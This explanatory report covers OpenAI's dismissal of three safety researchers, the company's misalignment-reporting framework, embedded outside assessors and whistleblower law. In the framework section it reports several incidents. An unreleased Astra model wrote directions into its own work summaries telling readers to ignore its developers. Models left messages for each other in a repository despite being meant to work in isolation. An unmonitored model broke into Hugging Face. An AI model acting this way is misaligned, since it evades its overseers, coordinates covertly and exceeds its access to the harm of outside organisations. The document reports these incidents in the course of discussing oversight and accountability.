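Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put the reason in writing. In the letter, the three added that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

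Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, which largely means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes before it answers. He said he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

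Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work on limits that several companies could accept. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual.

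OpenAI said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

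ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The day before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader had written in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the leader strongly endorsed the researchers' recommendations to keep external auditors inside the company, preserve monitorability and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

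Both sides agree on what OpenAI should do about outside evaluators. They disagree about whether the three broke any rule, how clear the rules were, and whether the alleged violations were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed which information the researchers mishandled, which policy they broke or when, and no further details seem to have come out since October.

The accounts may contradict each other less than they appear to, because a company can have a strict written policy that its staff routinely break with their managers' knowledge. If OpenAI was such a company, the three researchers could have broken the policy, as it says, while working the way everyone else did, as they say. But a manager there who wanted to be rid of someone could nearly always find a genuine violation, so proof of one wouldn't rule out a pretext. It would help more to know whether colleagues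 who had done the same things kept their jobs.

OpenAI has some good reasons to keep quiet. Employers rarely discuss dismissals in detail, and the details might reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect. But these reasons don't explain why Korbak got nothing in writing, if he is right about that. The company could also still publish the policy itself, which would let outsiders judge whether it was clear.

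### How much an unwritten norm protects

Nobody had written rules for what Korbak could tell METR in an investigation like this one, so it was left open, like the tasks in Coase's employment contract. He had to use his discretion, and METR had to rely on it. METR and OpenAI were cooperating voluntarily, but only OpenAI could decide afterwards that one of its employees had cooperated too much.

In George Baker and his colleagues' terms, OpenAI had only lent Korbak and Balesni the right to decide what outsiders learned about its models. A company has legitimate reasons to want that right back. An evaluator's notes could reveal a security weakness or a training method worth billions to a competitor, and a well-meaning employee can misjudge either.

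An unclear limit mostly affects the people who stay. Suppose an employee has 200 conversations with an evaluator in a year, and each carries a 1% chance that management will later treat it as a violation. Her chance of getting through the year without trouble is 13%. Clear rules that cut the risk to 0.1% per conversation would raise it to 82%. But she can get the same 82% without clearer rules by having only 20 conversations, and the evaluator would then learn far less.

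Colleagues have reason to be cautious even if the dismissals were fair. If OpenAI dismissed three people for flagrant violations but won't say what those were, a careful colleague can't tell how close she is to committing one. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

### Reporting a model's misbehaviour

Two weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI had written down a procedure for one kind of sensitive information: cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company tracks, investigates and discloses these cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it, and it goes on one of three tracks.

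| Track | When OpenAI promises a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later; mainly for complex cases involving other organisations |

If an employee thinks OpenAI should publish a case but their colleagues disagree, the employee can appeal to the Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on releases, and then to senior leadership.

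OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models left requests and answers for each other in an internal software repository, although they were supposed to work in isolation. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. A limit of six or 12 business days would be a great improvement.

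But cases that affect other organisations, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, go on the track with no fixed limit, and outsiders most need to hear about these. OpenAI can also delay details of any case for security or legal reasons. Whoever chooses the track largely controls the timing, and everyone who hears an appeal works for OpenAI. California requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it exempts those reports from its public records law. No outside body can make OpenAI publish a case under the framework.

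*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI will report incidents promptly when nobody can compel it to. Karl Koch wrote the article with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, who had resigned from DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. These delays came before the framework, so they don't show that it has failed. But outsiders will struggle to tell whether it works unless each report gives the date an employee first flagged the case.

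Employees had already raised concerns through less formal channels. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If the emails were sent before the break-in, they weaken Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated it. In that case, some of his colleagues evidently thought monitoring mattered, and the company could have acted on their warnings.

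In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith through the proper channels. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, reviewed a revised version of the policy and found real progress. OpenAI had made safety concerns a separate category, with examples such as gaps in testing, and had given its compliance team a central role, which made the process less dependent on its lawyers. The policy helps employees who think the company is making a mistake, but it gives much less guidance to those whose assigned work is to explain the company to outsiders.

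### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September, Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do it. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on superintelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access.

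OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four outside assessors it brought in that November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four good choices. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

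This goes well beyond the practice that OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described, in which outsiders tested models to check particular claims about their abilities and safeguards. The new assessors can also see training records and unreleased models. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and may publicly explain the limits on its work.

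Apollo's assessors face strict rules on talking to OpenAI employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

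Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

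Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more information and may ask it to redact non-public material. Transluce accepts no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so under these terms the public might never learn of a similar problem, or might learn of it only once the model was on sale.

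The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. These arrangements help the directors but do little for an employee who wants to tell an assessor in confidence that her managers are wrong. She can now find out in advance whether she may have that conversation, but she has to tell the company about it.

Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about the promise, because the assessors mostly can't ask staff unplanned questions over lunch as an employee can. The three researchers' fears therefore came true only in part. OpenAI kept control of whom assessors talk to, but METR got deeper access to its training runs.

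### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shown three outside researchers a document on safety and security to get their comments, after removing a sensitive detail, and that sharing such ideas was normal at OpenAI. He had previously annoyed executives by sending the board a memo on the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

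Balesni also said he had removed sensitive details and followed the norms of the time. Two former employees' accounts can't prove that OpenAI treats people unfairly, because anyone it dismissed for leaking would have reason to claim it does. But the company has known since 2024 that safety researchers and managers could disagree about what staff may share with outside experts, so it had more than two years to write an explicit rule and show it to staff.

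The next month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. People who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and had left in April, refused to sign even though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. But Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

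In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal conduct, and few laws governed the risks they worried about. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", a description METR would fit well.

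### What the law protects

California adopted some of these ideas in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. The law protects only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, whether they work for the largest developers or for smaller ones that train comparable models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

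SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so an employee with a vague worry that safety work is falling behind may have no protection under it. An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but it doesn't cover dangers that are still legal.

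Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. They protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. People may report a breach inside the company or to an authority. They may go public if an earlier report got no proper response, or in some cases if there is an imminent danger to the public. An employee in OpenAI's Dublin office could clearly use these rules, but a researcher dismissed by an American company in San Francisco probably could not.

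The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report serious dangers to the public, even if the company had broken no law, and employers could not make them sign away this protection. Congress has not passed the bill. If it is still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

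### Whether any of these rules would have covered the three

| Rule | What it protects or allows | Would it have covered them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Concerns raised in good faith through its channels | Only if a concern was the real reason for dismissal |
| Misalignment reporting framework | Flagging a case for internal review | No, because the dispute was about other conduct |
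| Rules for embedded assessors | Approved employees talking to assessors | Probably some of Korbak's work, but the rules came later |
| SB 53 | Safety staff reporting grave dangers to officials or superiors | Only if such a report contributed to dismissal |
| EU whistleblower rules | Reporting breaches of the AI Act | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reporting dangers to officials, Congress or superiors | Not in force, and it leaves out private evaluators |
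| *Right to Warn* principles | Raising concerns with an independent expert body | Perhaps Korbak and Balesni, but OpenAI isn't bound by them |

None of the laws protects an employee for telling a private organisation such as METR about a danger. Legislators have reason to exclude such organisations, because anyone can call themselves an independent evaluator, while officials have a legal duty to handle secrets properly. But AI companies and organisations like METR employ most of the people who can judge whether a model is becoming harder to monitor. A legislature could close the gap by approving particular evaluators, protecting disclosures to them, and penalising evaluators that leak secrets.

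Even that might not have helped. By his own account, Korbak was doing a job OpenAI had given him when he talked to METR, not blowing the whistle. Balesni was negotiating with competitors over a shared commitment, and Wang had opened an email. Whistleblower laws are written for employees who disclose something against their employer's wishes, so they fit badly when the employer asked for the cooperation and later objected to how someone did it. A written description of what each of them could share, with a manager's approval for anything beyond it, would have protected them better.

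Their strongest legal argument would be that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising concerns inside the company. Balesni says he discussed monitorability with executives and board members, and SB 53 could protect those conversations if he was warning of a grave enough danger. He would first have to show that his warnings had more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate reason. That would be hard to prove if it had kept other employees who shared similar documents.

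Wang would face the same test, and her dispute is the easiest to check because a court could order OpenAI to produce its records of her requests to IT, when she opened the email and when she told the executive.
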